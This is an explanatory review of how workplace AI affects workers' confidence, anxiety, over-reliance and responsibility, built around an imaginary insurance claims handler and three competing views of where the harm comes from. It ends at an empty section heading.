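# Risks to Workers and Decisions When Organisations Deploy AI: Confidence, Anxiety, Time Pressure, Over-reliance and Responsibility

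## What the risks are and how they are classified

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft documents, sort applications, recommend decisions and sometimes complete whole tasks without human involvement. This creates risks for their staff and for the quality of their decisions. Employees may lose confidence in their abilities, enjoy their jobs less or worry about losing them. They may also rush decisions or copy them from the AI, and nobody may take responsibility when a decision goes wrong. Psychologists, management researchers, engineers, philosophers and lawyers have each studied parts of the problem, often using different terms for the same thing. An organisation that uses an AI system is called its *deployer*, while the organisation that built it is the developer. For example, an insurer that subscribes to a chatbot is a deployer, regardless of who trained the model.

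An imaginary claims handler at such an insurer faces nearly all of these risks. The handler must close 60 claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves eight minutes for each, but reading a thick file carefully takes twenty. Software reads each file and recommends paying the claim, refusing it or passing it to an investigator, and the handler approves or overrides the recommendation. Most of the recommendations look sensible. By mid-afternoon the handler is approving nearly all of them after a glance at the summary, including a refusal the software recommended because it misread a policy date.

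### Effects on the worker

*Self-efficacy* is a person's belief that they can do a given task themselves. A handler who once settled insurance claims unaided may, after a year of approving an AI's recommendations, no longer feel sure of managing without them. People sometimes doubt an ability they still have or trust one that has faded, so a fall in self-efficacy does not prove a fall in skill. *AI self-efficacy* is the separate belief that one can use AI well. The handler might gain it while losing confidence in judging claims, so a questionnaire about one belief does not measure the other.

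Dissatisfaction is the simplest effect. A handler who used to weigh evidence now clicks "approve" and likes the job less. *AI anxiety* is worry or fear about AI, such as fear of losing one's job to it or of failing to learn to use it. *Technostress* is strain from the demands of technology at work, such as overload, complexity and constant change. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research in fields from journalism to defence, groups anxiety and technostress together, but a worker can have one without the other. For example, a handler two years from retirement may have no fear of being replaced but still find the third new interface in a year exhausting.

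### Effects on the decision

*Time pressure* means having less time for a decision than it takes to judge carefully. A handler given eight minutes for a file that needs twenty is under time pressure, though eight minutes is probably enough for a cracked phone screen. Under time pressure, the handler is likely to judge superficially, checking whether the recommendation looks reasonable but not whether the file supports it.

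*Over-reliance* is following AI output when it is wrong and the person could have known better. A claims handler who approves a refusal based on the wrong policy date has over-relied on the AI if the correct date is on page four of the file, but not if nothing in the file could have revealed the mistake. *Under-reliance* is the opposite error, rejecting or ignoring AI output when it is right and the person is wrong. An insurer that worries only about over-reliance can push its staff into under-reliance, and claimants lose money either way. Experimenters can measure the two only in cases where they already know the right answer, which everyday claims work seldom provides.

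*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information, or to miss what the machine did not flag. It can cause over-reliance, but so can a quota that leaves a handler no time to question the software. The two causes look alike to an observer because the handler accepts the software's suggestion in both cases.

Two further terms concern who is responsible for the refusal. *Diffusion of responsibility* occurs when each party feels or takes less responsibility because others, here including a machine, share in the decision. The handler assumes the software has checked the dates, the team that runs the software assumes the handler will catch its mistakes, and the manager who set the quota assumes one or the other has. A *responsibility gap* occurs when nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm. Diffusion can occur without a gap, because it concerns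 how people feel and behave rather than what would be fair. For example, the insurer may plainly owe the claimant compensation even though everyone involved thinks the mistake was someone else's.

The risks also depend heavily on how the employer divides the work. In *augmentation*, AI supports a worker who does the task. In *automation*, AI does the task without the worker, as when an insurer lets software pay small claims that no employee sees. The imaginary handler's work counts as augmentation, but after several hours of glancing and approving, it differs little from automation.

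### How one risk may feed another

These effects may reinforce each other. A handler who doubts their own judgment may defer to the software more often and so get less practice at reading files. With less practice, the doubt grows and becomes partly justified. This loop is a plausible hypothesis, but each link in it needs separate evidence.

Ahmed and colleagues propose several such links. Checking AI output tires people, and tired people take shortcuts, such as accepting what the machine recommends. Long reliance on AI wears down people's skills, and declining confidence in their own expertise then increases their anxiety. Employees who feel overwhelmed hand more tasks to AI to cope, which deepens their dependence. Ahmed and colleagues call this a burnout-reliance cycle. They assembled the model from studies of separate links in separate fields, and they acknowledge that the strength and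 direction of most of the relationships remain largely untested. They also point out that researchers in the field rely heavily on short laboratory studies, while lost skill and lost professional identity may take months or years to appear.

The direction of cause and effect is harder to establish. Suppose a survey finds that workers who defer to AI more have less confidence. Deferring may have lowered their confidence, less confident people may have deferred more to begin with, or a heavy workload may have caused both. Only a study that follows the same people over time, or one that assigns some of them to use AI and others not, can separate these explanations. Using the software could also make a handler more confident, if the handler learns from its good recommendations.

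Researchers disagree about what to blame in a case like the handler's. The *tool view* is that using AI itself weakens people's thinking, skill and confidence. The *management view* is that the harm comes mainly from targets, workload and unclear rules set by employers. The *benefit view* is that AI helps most workers and decisions, and that ignoring good advice is the larger loss.

### Where existing classifications place these risks

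Whether the handler's troubles count as an "AI risk" depends on the definition. *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, a blog post by Alan Turing Institute researcher Leone de Castris, compares four frameworks for managing AI risk and finds two approaches. International standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 define risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Product-safety rules, including the European Union's AI Act, define it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm here means damage to health, property, the environment or people's fundamental rights. Under the organisational definition, the handler's anxiety matters once it leads to sick leave, resignations or bad decisions. Under the product-safety definition, it can matter as a harm to health even if the insurer loses no money. The post also lists the skills and attention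 span of human supervisors among the sources of risk, which is a problem for any deployer whose main safeguard is a person who approves the output.

The broadest attempt to collect such lists is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. The March 2026 version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks. The frameworks came from a search that returned 17,288 records and from expert recommendations. Different frameworks often list the same risk, so there are fewer than 1,725 distinct risks.

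The researchers sorted the entries in two ways. A causal classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment. A second classification sorts risks by the kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Three of the subdomains cover much of the handler's case:

- *Overreliance and unsafe use* (5.1) covers users who trust or depend on AI systems inappropriately. It is much wider than over-reliance as defined above, since it includes emotional attachment to chatbots and treating them as human.
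- *Loss of human agency and autonomy* (5.2) covers people who delegate key decisions to AI, and AI decisions that reduce human control. Among the possible results are feelings of disempowerment and a weakening of people's ability to think for themselves.
- *Increased inequality and decline in employment quality* (6.2) covers automated jobs, worse jobs and exploitative dependence of workers on employers.

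The Repository's categories fit these risks only loosely. No subdomain deals specifically with workers' anxiety or with their confidence in their own abilities. Difficulty in holding anyone accountable appears under lack of transparency (7.4), as a result of systems that nobody can explain, but the handler's insurer could have perfectly transparent software and still find that nobody takes responsibility for the refusal. The causal classification has a similar weakness. Slattery and colleagues attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and put the rest in a category for unclear cases and for risks that arise between the two. They note that the source frameworks rarely explain how such interactions work, yet most of the risk in the handler's case comes from the interaction between the handler, a quota and a recommendation. The Repository also leaves out how likely or severe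 each risk is and how one affects another, which Slattery and colleagues list as limitations. A deployer can therefore use it to check for overlooked risks, but not to decide which to address first.

### Scenarios for 2,078 job tasks

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) drew 2,078 computer-based tasks, covering 209 job roles in 20 industries, from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in their occupations. For each task, it asked a language model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, to write up to five scenarios in which an AI agent (a system that can take actions towards a goal with some independence) might cause harm. The prompt told the model to consider the technology, how people interact with it and the wider effects on organisations and society. The model produced 8,356 scenarios and labelled each by severity and by whether the harm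 arises under automation or augmentation.

To check the scenarios, the researchers recruited 45 workers from 10 of the job roles. Each worker rated ten scenarios from their own role, and the average score for plausibility was 4.03 out of 5. A second language model rated the whole set, and its average was higher, at 4.81. The workers gave 450 ratings in total, but people in the same role rated the same ten scenarios, so the ratings cover about 100 distinct scenarios, a little over 1% of the set.

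The researchers then sorted the scenarios into 15 categories. They built this classification by extending an earlier one for generative AI and adding 233 real incidents and failures. The table shows the categories that matter most for workers and for the firm.

| Category | Scenarios | Share of all | Rated high or critical | Arising under augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 2,558 | 30.6% | 88% | 69% |
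| Capability erosion | 1,782 | 21.3% | 21% | 97% |
| Operational failures | 744 | 8.9% | 60% | 17% |
| Reputational risks | 518 | 6.2% | 55% | 28% |
| Financial losses | 485 | 5.8% | 70% | 9% |
| Physical risks | 467 | 5.6% | 91% | 32% |
| Psychological and social risks | 339 | 4.1% | 25% | 88% |
| Employment displacement | 82 | 1.0% | 93% | 1% |

*Erroneous actions* are cases where an agent misreads a situation, gives wrong advice or carries out a task wrongly. In most of these scenarios, a worker was present who could have stopped the mistake, as the handler could have stopped the refusal. Inventing facts, the failure chatbots are best known for, accounts for only 57 scenarios in the set.

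Of the 1,782 scenarios in *capability erosion*, 1,420 concern workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces, which is closer to over-reliance than to the fading skills the name suggests. The model rated most of them as limited in severity, and La Malfa and colleagues argue that slow harm of this kind is easy to miss until it is hard to reverse.

The study's most useful idea is to separate AI that does a task alone from AI that assists a person (augmentation). The scenarios mostly describe losses to the organisation when AI works alone, and harm to the person being assisted under augmentation. About four in five of the scenarios about harm to people involve augmentation, though physical injury and job loss are exceptions. These scenarios give employers some reason to look more closely at augmentation, which they often regard as the gentler way to introduce AI.

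All 8,356 scenarios are anticipated, and the percentages describe what one language model wrote in answer to one prompt, so these figures are not evidence that such harm is common. The prompt asked for risks in the interaction between people and agents, so it is no surprise that the model supplied many. The workers confirmed that the scenarios they saw could happen, but this does not show how often they do. La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading the counts as estimates of frequency in real workplaces.

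Their work shows that general-purpose lists can fail to separate workplace risks. When 26 workers classified 130 of these risks using the seven domains of the MIT Repository, they chose the domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations in 52% of their answers. The workers found the new classification somewhat easier to use than the generative AI classification it extends, preferring the new one in 54 comparisons and the older one in 30, with 46 ties.

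### How many people and firms use AI at work

Figures on AI use show how many people these risks could reach. In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of running survey results. In finance, 29% used it daily. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported Gallup's finding that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort.

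Counts of firms give lower figures. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported on 4 December that 25.0% of US establishments use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, based on US Census Bureau survey figures. In early May, the same survey found 19.8% overall and 33.9% in finance and insurance, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the Bureau widened its question that month from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function.

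The gap between 53% of employees and 25% of establishments has ordinary explanations. Gallup counts even people who use AI only a few times a year, whereas the Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks. Large firms also adopt AI more often and employ more people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Some workers use AI at firms that have never formally adopted it, so an employer can face the risks of deploying AI without having decided to deploy it. Workers who use AI do not necessarily use it for much of their work. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a national survey which found that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in May 2026, but that it took up only 6.3%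 of all work hours.

Of the firms in the working paper that use AI, 66% use it solely to support workers in their tasks, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. Usually, therefore, a person still does the job with help from software, as the handler does. In a Gallup survey, 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI, and 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. So at least 23% of US employees work for an organisation that has brought in AI without, as far as they know, communicating a clear plan for it.

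## Three views of where the harm comes from

The imaginary claims handler approved a refusal based on a misread date. A researcher who holds the tool view might blame months of letting software do the reading, and one who holds the management view might blame the quota of 60 claims a day. A researcher who holds the benefit view might ask how many correct recommendations the handler would have overturned by trusting the software less. Few researchers hold any of these views in a pure form, but each view has its own explanation of how the harm happens and its own remedy.

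### The tool view

The classic argument for the tool view comes from Bainbridge (1983), whose *Ironies of Automation* concerns industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can, leaving the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator usually still has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

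Taking over from an automated system requires skills that people lose without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched the process for a long time may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades without use, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would have no way to acquire.

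Someone who steps in suddenly also has little sense of the current situation. Manual operators used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes early to see what the process was doing. A claims handler who has read only the software's summary is at a similar disadvantage when a claimant rings to dispute the decision.

According to the studies Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can copy figures without taking them in. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, yet asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can at best judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

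This kind of work is boring but carries heavy responsibility, and it gives people no chance to gain or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires. It also takes away the status that comes with skill. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process back to manual.

Bainbridge reasoned from existing studies and ran no new experiment, so how far the argument applies to office work with AI is a matter of judgment. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog essay, applies it to office staff who supervise AI agents. Many people already do something similar. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed more than 11,000 workers in 14 markets, and 47% reported spending more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself, according to Consultancy.com.au's *BCG: AI is reshaping jobs faster than companies are reshaping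 work* (2026).

One weakness of the analogy is that attention lapses when faults are rare, whereas software that reads insurance claims may make several mistakes a day. A handler who catches one every hour stays in practice. Better software would make the problem worse, because the handler would have fewer errors to practise on and less reason to expect one. Bainbridge similarly concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a human to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training their operators.

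Fading skill is not the same as fading confidence. To connect the two, holders of the tool view can turn to the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of where self-efficacy comes from. Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, named four sources:

- *Mastery* is the experience of succeeding at the task oneself. The handler settles a difficult claim, and the decision survives an appeal.
- *Watching others* means seeing someone else manage it, such as a colleague at the next desk.
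- *Encouragement* is being told that one can do it.
- *Bodily state* covers signs such as a racing heart, which people may read as evidence that they cannot cope.

Bandura considered mastery especially influential because it comes from personal experience. The evidence came mostly from phobia treatment, where patients who faced what they feared changed their behaviour more than patients who only imagined facing it.

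Handing a task to AI removes this source of confidence. If the software reads the file and recommends a decision, a good outcome is evidence that the software works, but little evidence that the claims handler has good judgment. The other sources may weaken too. Colleagues who use the same software no longer show how to settle a claim without it, and a manager's encouragement is less convincing to someone who has not done the job unaided for a year.

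However, this argument does not fully explain why a handler's confidence would fall. Bandura wrote that successes raise people's belief in their ability and that repeated failures lower it. A handler who stops settling claims unaided has neither successes nor failures, so their confidence might stay the same. Something else has to happen for it to fall, such as a struggle with the next claim that the software cannot read. Bandura's theory also implies that the danger is greater for trainees than for veterans, because failures do most damage before a person has built up strong confidence. Once people doubt their ability, they avoid the task or give up sooner, and so miss the successes that would have corrected the doubt. A handler who decides each claim before looking at the recommendation would keep the experience of mastery, even with the same software.

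In *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, an article for BCG, Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026) argue that generative AI increasingly replaces human thinking, whereas older tools such as calculators and satellite navigation support it. They describe a "cognitive debt" in which frequent users gradually lose critical thinking, judgment, curiosity and originality. In the extreme case, which some psychologists call cognitive surrender, people accept an AI's answer with hardly any thought of their own. Researchers at Imperial College London warn that when AI causes skills to waste away, people's self-efficacy, or confidence in their own abilities, can suffer as well.

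Stackpole reports in *‘AI gravity’ is pulling you toward dependency. Here’s how to push back* that Eric So, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, uses "AI gravity" to mean the constant pressure to hand over more thinking in order to be more efficient. Some of that pressure comes from the tool's convenience. But in most workplaces the employer decides how efficient people have to be, which is the starting point of the management view.

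### The management view

Two theories that predate generative AI explain how the same tool can strain one worker and help another. Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and colleagues introduced the *job demands-resources model* in 2001 to explain burnout. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as a heavy workload, tight deadlines or angry customers. Resources are the parts that help people meet those demands or learn from the work, such as support from colleagues, useful feedback and control over how they work.

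Demands and resources affect people through separate processes. High demands exhaust people, who then make mistakes and fall ill. People withdraw from their work when they lack resources and become more engaged when they have plenty. The two also interact, so a heavy workload does less damage to someone who has good support and some control over it.

On this account, software can be either a demand or a resource. For the handler, this can depend on the quota the insurer sets. Suppose the handler needs twenty minutes for each claim without the software and closes 24 in an eight-hour day. The software finds the relevant pages, which cuts a careful decision to twelve minutes. With a quota of 40 claims a day, the handler can check every one properly, and the insurer still gains 16 claims a day. With a quota of 60, the handler has eight minutes for each claim and must skip part of the checking.

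*Technostress theory* deals with technology specifically. In studies published in 2007 and 2008, Monideepa Tarafdar, T. S. Ragu-Nathan and colleagues described five sources of technostress:

- *Overload*: technology makes people work faster or longer.
- *Invasion*: it reaches into their private time.
- *Complexity*: it is hard to learn.
- *Insecurity*: people fear losing their jobs to it, or to colleagues who use it better.
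- *Uncertainty*: it keeps changing.

The researchers also found that training, technical support and involving staff when the organisation introduces new technology reduce the strain. Employers control all three. They have less control over complexity, which depends partly on the product, so under this theory management is not solely to blame.

Researchers have tested both theories mainly with questionnaires, which is a weakness because an unhappy worker may report both a heavier workload and more strain. Bainbridge's paper, usually a source for the tool view, also gives some early support to the management view. It cites a preliminary study, also correlational, in which operators with more controllable processes reported less stress and better health, and those with more varied activities had a stronger sense of achievement.

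MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG convene a panel of experts every year to discuss responsible AI, the practices organisations use to keep their AI safe and fair. In 2026 they asked the panel whether those practices should cover effects on the workforce as well as risks from the AI systems themselves. Nearly 80% agreed or strongly agreed, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact*. The question was about what organisations should do, so the result does not measure how common or serious the panel thought the harm was.

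*Beyond the Model*, a report by Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe, names five effects on workers, according to People Managing People's *There’s a Name for What’s Happening to Your Employees’ Judgment*. They are over-reliance, skills atrophy (the loss of skills through disuse), disempowerment, work intensification and "AI brain fry". Over-reliance and skills atrophy could arise from the tool alone, while work intensification and disempowerment depend much more on what the employer does with it. The proposed remedies are all for employers. Renieris and colleagues want them to weigh these effects when deciding whether to buy an AI tool, and to tell workers openly how AI will change or eliminate their tasks and what support they will get.

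Bruno Bioni, a member of the panel and the founder of Data Privacy Brasil, emphasises power more. Bioni points to digital labour platforms, where the tool is hard to distinguish from management because algorithms set pay, allocate shifts and rank workers. Bioni's remedies include collective agreements that limit surveillance and require consultation before an employer deploys AI.

The most precise figures are for "brain fry", mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. The term comes from a study of 1,488 US workers at large companies, which BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) summarises. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it. People Managing People adds that workers who monitored AI reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did not. Isarta's *Brain Fry* describes how workers' ratings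 of their own productivity rose with the number of AI tools they used, up to three, and then fell. It also notes that University of California, Berkeley researchers who spent eight months inside a software company similarly concluded that AI intensifies work.

These findings fit both the tool view and the management view. Monitoring is the task Bainbridge warned about, but employers usually decide how many systems each person monitors. The survey cannot show which view is right, because it did not assign anyone to monitor AI. The workers most at risk included people seen as high performers, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Those people may have had more work to begin with. Gabriella Kellerman, one of the study's authors, described brain fry to UNLEASH (2026) as an "early warning indicator" of what intensive AI use can do.

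Firms that tried to use AI to improve jobs provide further evidence for the management view. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) draws on three years of research, including interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies. The MIT researchers found that one common approach was to use generative AI on tedious bottlenecks that kept workers from the tasks they valued most. An insurer doing this would have the software sort attachments and leave the handler to judge claims. The findings suggest that employers can choose where to apply AI. But they come from what the summary calls leading companies, so they are weaker evidence about an employer that buys a chatbot and raises everyone's targets.

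Defenders of the management view also go too far if they treat every harm as proof of bad management, because then no result could count against the view. A laboratory experiment is a fair test, since volunteers have no quota and no fear of dismissal. If they still copy an AI's mistakes when they have plenty of time, targets and workload cannot be the whole explanation.

### The benefit view

Supporters of the benefit view start by pointing out that, in many fields, simple statistical formulas have long predicted outcomes better than experts do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. People still often choose the human forecaster, a tendency the paper calls *algorithm aversion*.

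One view is that people forgive mistakes by humans more readily than mistakes by machines. A driver who leaves the usual route and arrives twenty minutes late will probably shrug it off. If a satellite navigation system had recommended the same detour, many drivers would hesitate to trust it again.

Dietvorst and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done on their course. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw how accurate the model was on 15 students, another saw how accurate their own predictions were, another saw both, and the last saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's predictions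 or their own for ten more students.

Participants who had seen the model make predictions had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecasters. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five experiments, so people who rejected it could expect to earn less. In medicine, patients could die if the same reaction led a doctor to dismiss a correct warning because the system had once raised a false alarm.

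Supporters of this view worry that campaigns against over-reliance can increase errors. Suppose the insurer's software is wrong on 8 claims in every 100, and the handler, working alone, is wrong on 15. A handler who accepts every recommendation makes 8 errors. The insurer then tells its staff to be more sceptical. The handler now catches 2 of the software's 8 errors but also overturns 6 correct recommendations, making 12 errors in total. If all errors are equally serious, scepticism helps only when people correct more mistakes than they introduce.

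The argument depends on the software being more accurate than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues knew their model was more accurate because they had the students' actual results. A deployer seldom has such a record for a chatbot that summarises insurance files, and research on statistical formulas does not provide one. If the handler were wrong on 5 claims in 100 and the software on 8, approving everything the software suggested would raise the number of errors from 5 to 8.

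Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. They also point out that other researchers have misread the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, which measured how people react to seeing an algorithm make a mistake, not how often people use algorithms in general. Both findings can be true, since people may trust an algorithm at first and abandon it after they first see it make a mistake.

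The 2015 experiments also made participants choose between using the algorithm for all ten predictions and using it for none, whereas most workers can accept one recommendation and reject the next. Giving people some control appears to help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

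The benefit view also covers how workers feel. In a survey that BCG published in 2026, two-thirds of regular AI users said they had enjoyed their work more since adopting AI. This is weak evidence that AI caused the increase, because people who disliked the tools may never have become regular users, and BCG advises companies on adopting AI.

Fear of blame may be another reason people refuse good advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting another person. A handler who expects this criticism has a reason to ignore the software even when it is probably right.

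### Where the views agree and where they conflict

The tool view and the benefit view often concern different periods. Software can improve an insurer's decisions this year while its handlers slowly lose the ability to work without it. Bainbridge even assumes that the computer usually decides better than the operator. The insurer might see fewer errors for several years and then many when the software fails.

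The tool view and the management view overlap most on remedies. Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or training them on simulators where that was impractical. Only an employer can arrange either. The views can also coexist within one organisation. BCG's consultants have warned that AI erodes thinking, helped write a report that puts the duty on employers, and published figures on how much people enjoy using AI.

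Workers' own habits also matter, and none of the three views covers them in much depth. Fortune (2026) describes a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a complex business problem. They worked with it in three very different ways, which had different effects on their performance and the skills they developed. Since they all used the same model, the model alone cannot explain these differences.

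The views conflict in practice when an employer has to choose what to do. Settling claims without software for an hour a day keeps the handler in practice, but on the benefit view the handler makes worse decisions during that hour. A lower quota gives the handler time to check, but it reduces the insurer's output and may achieve little if people stop paying attention no matter how much time they have.

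Predictions about time pressure also conflict, and early evidence suggests that pressure does not always make people defer to a machine. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper on people who shared a task with a computer. They let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

The table shows what each view implies for the disputed questions. Some entries follow from the mechanism a view proposes, and not all of its supporters have made those claims.

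| Question | Tool view | Management view | Benefit view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Falls as people stop doing the task themselves, especially among trainees | Falls where staff lack training, support or control | Holds steady or rises as people do better work and learn from good advice |
| Anxiety and satisfaction | Worsen as skilled work turns into monitoring | Worsen with heavier workloads, job insecurity and constant change; improve with support | Improve for most users as AI takes over tedious work |
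| Over-reliance | Occurs even when people have time and no targets | Occurs mainly when targets leave no time to check | Occurs, but costs less than ignoring good advice |
| Time pressure | Adds to a problem that exists without it | Is a main cause of harm, and employers can reduce it | Makes accurate AI more valuable, because hurried people judge worse alone |
| Responsibility | People answer for decisions they can no longer judge properly | Nobody feels responsible because the employer has not said who is | Fear of blame makes people reject good advice |
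| Remedies | Regular practice without AI; deciding before seeing its answer | Lower quotas, clear roles, training and consultation | Measuring accuracy; letting people adjust AI output; encouraging use where AI does better |

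## Whether using AI lowers workers' confidence in their own ability

In a single experiment, pasting in AI-written text lowered people's confidence in their own writing within half an hour, while developing a text with the AI's help did not seem to. In at least one large survey, employees who used AI more were more confident. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different beliefs and confident people may use AI differently to begin with.

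### Pasting AI text and collaborating with AI

Yidan Yin of Penn State University and three colleagues at the University of Southern California published the experiment in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. According to a Penn State press release, *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026), they recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. Each participant did two writing tasks similar to those in their own job. For the first, the researchers told one group to write without AI, another to work on their own ideas with AI, and a third to copy and paste the AI's response. Everyone wrote the second without AI.

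After each task, participants rated how confident they were in their ability to do it without AI. They also rated how meaningful the work felt, how much the text felt like their own, how much they enjoyed the task and how satisfied they were with the result. The experiment took 20 to 30 minutes.

After the first task, people who had pasted rated their ownership of the text nearly 20% lower than people who had written it themselves, and their self-efficacy and sense of meaning nearly 10% lower. The ratings of people who had collaborated with the AI did not differ meaningfully from those of the manual writers. A 10% drop is modest. If the manual writers had averaged 5.5 on a seven-point scale, the pasters would have averaged just under 5, which is still fairly confident.

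At first, participants who pasted AI output reported up to 29% higher enjoyment of the task and satisfaction with the result than those who wrote manually. Both fell sharply when they had to write for themselves, and their satisfaction ended up 21% below that of people who had written without AI both times. The fall was smaller for participants who had collaborated with the AI. Those who had pasted also remained lower in self-efficacy and sense of meaning after the second task.

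The researchers decided which participants would paste, so the result does not just reflect the kind of person who likes pasting. Only one of the two AI groups lost confidence, which counts against the simplest version of the tool view. A supporter of that view could reply that AI makes pasting so easy that most people will end up doing it. The experiment cannot test this because participants did not choose their method. Yin partly blames employers, arguing that a company that asks staff to use AI only to maximise their productivity may encourage pasting, because it saves time.

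Half an hour is too short a time for someone to forget how to write a memo, so the drop in confidence must have a cause other than lost skill. Yin suggests that people see the AI do the task well and conclude that it could replace them. This would explain why confidence falls in someone who has merely stopped doing a task, which the argument from Bandura's theory does not. A person who compares their own draft with a fluent one from an AI may feel that they have failed, even if their draft is as good as anything they wrote last year.

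According to the press release, people cannot easily undo the loss by going back to working without AI. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a second task that participants finished minutes after the first. Yin also predicts that passive use could make people enjoy their jobs less in the long term. The effect might build up over a year of pasting AI output, or it might fade as people get used to the AI's fluency.

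### A survey in which heavier AI users were more confident

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Trust the Machine or Trust Yourself*, surveyed employees in China in three rounds between January and March 2025. They asked about AI use in the first round, self-efficacy in the second and willingness to take risks at work in the third. Their final sample was 442 people, most of them women and more than half working in manufacturing or information technology. This reported total is inconsistent with the second round, which produced only 426 valid replies.

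Employees who used AI more had higher self-efficacy. The correlation was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which is high for a study of this kind. Han and colleagues concluded that using AI increases self-efficacy, but they measured each person's self-efficacy only once, in the second round, so they could not tell whether it had changed. Employees who scored highly may have been just as confident before they used AI.

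Some of the link between AI use and self-efficacy may come from workers' keenness to learn. When Han and colleagues accounted for how keen people were to learn new things at work, the estimated link shrank by more than a third, from 0.52 to 0.32. People who are keen to learn may take up new tools early and also feel capable, without either causing the other. Part of the remaining link could be a real benefit of using AI, and part could reflect traits that the survey did not cover.

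Heavy AI users were the most confident employees in the sample, which would be unlikely if using AI at work usually left people full of self-doubt. The link between AI use and self-efficacy was stronger among people who were keen to learn, as one would expect if they used AI to understand their work better. But the survey measured how much people used AI, not how they used it. Someone who habitually pastes AI output and someone who works with it carefully could both agree with the item "I use artificial intelligence to perform most of my work tasks".

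Researchers often start from Bandura's theory whether they expect AI to raise or lower workers' confidence. *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior* argues that when people complete a difficult task with AI, they count the success as evidence of their own competence. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI* argues that AI deprives people of such successes. The two arguments differ over whether a claims handler who approves a correct AI recommendation counts it as their own success, which may vary from one handler to the next.

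### Confidence in creative work

The dissertation *The Human Factor in AI Integration* (Francis Xavier, 2025) examines *creative self-efficacy*, the belief that one can come up with new and useful ideas. It combines three studies with 1,456 participants in total. The first compared professionals in the United Kingdom and Mexico who were getting help from AI for the first time. Their creative self-efficacy did not change overall, and they felt slightly more control over their work.

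Results differed between groups. Creative self-efficacy fell modestly among men and rose among collectivist participants, who put more weight on the group than on the individual. In the second study, which followed people through several sessions with AI, collectivist participants continued to gain creative confidence. Participants' sense of control dipped at first, especially among men, and recovered as they got used to the AI. This recovery suggests that a first reaction to AI may not last, which is a reason for caution about half-hour experiments such as Yin's.

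The differences between men and women and between cultures need to be replicated before an employer acts on them, since groups within a sample may differ by chance. The lack of an overall change in confidence is more informative, because it fits neither a general loss nor a general gain.

### Whether low confidence comes first

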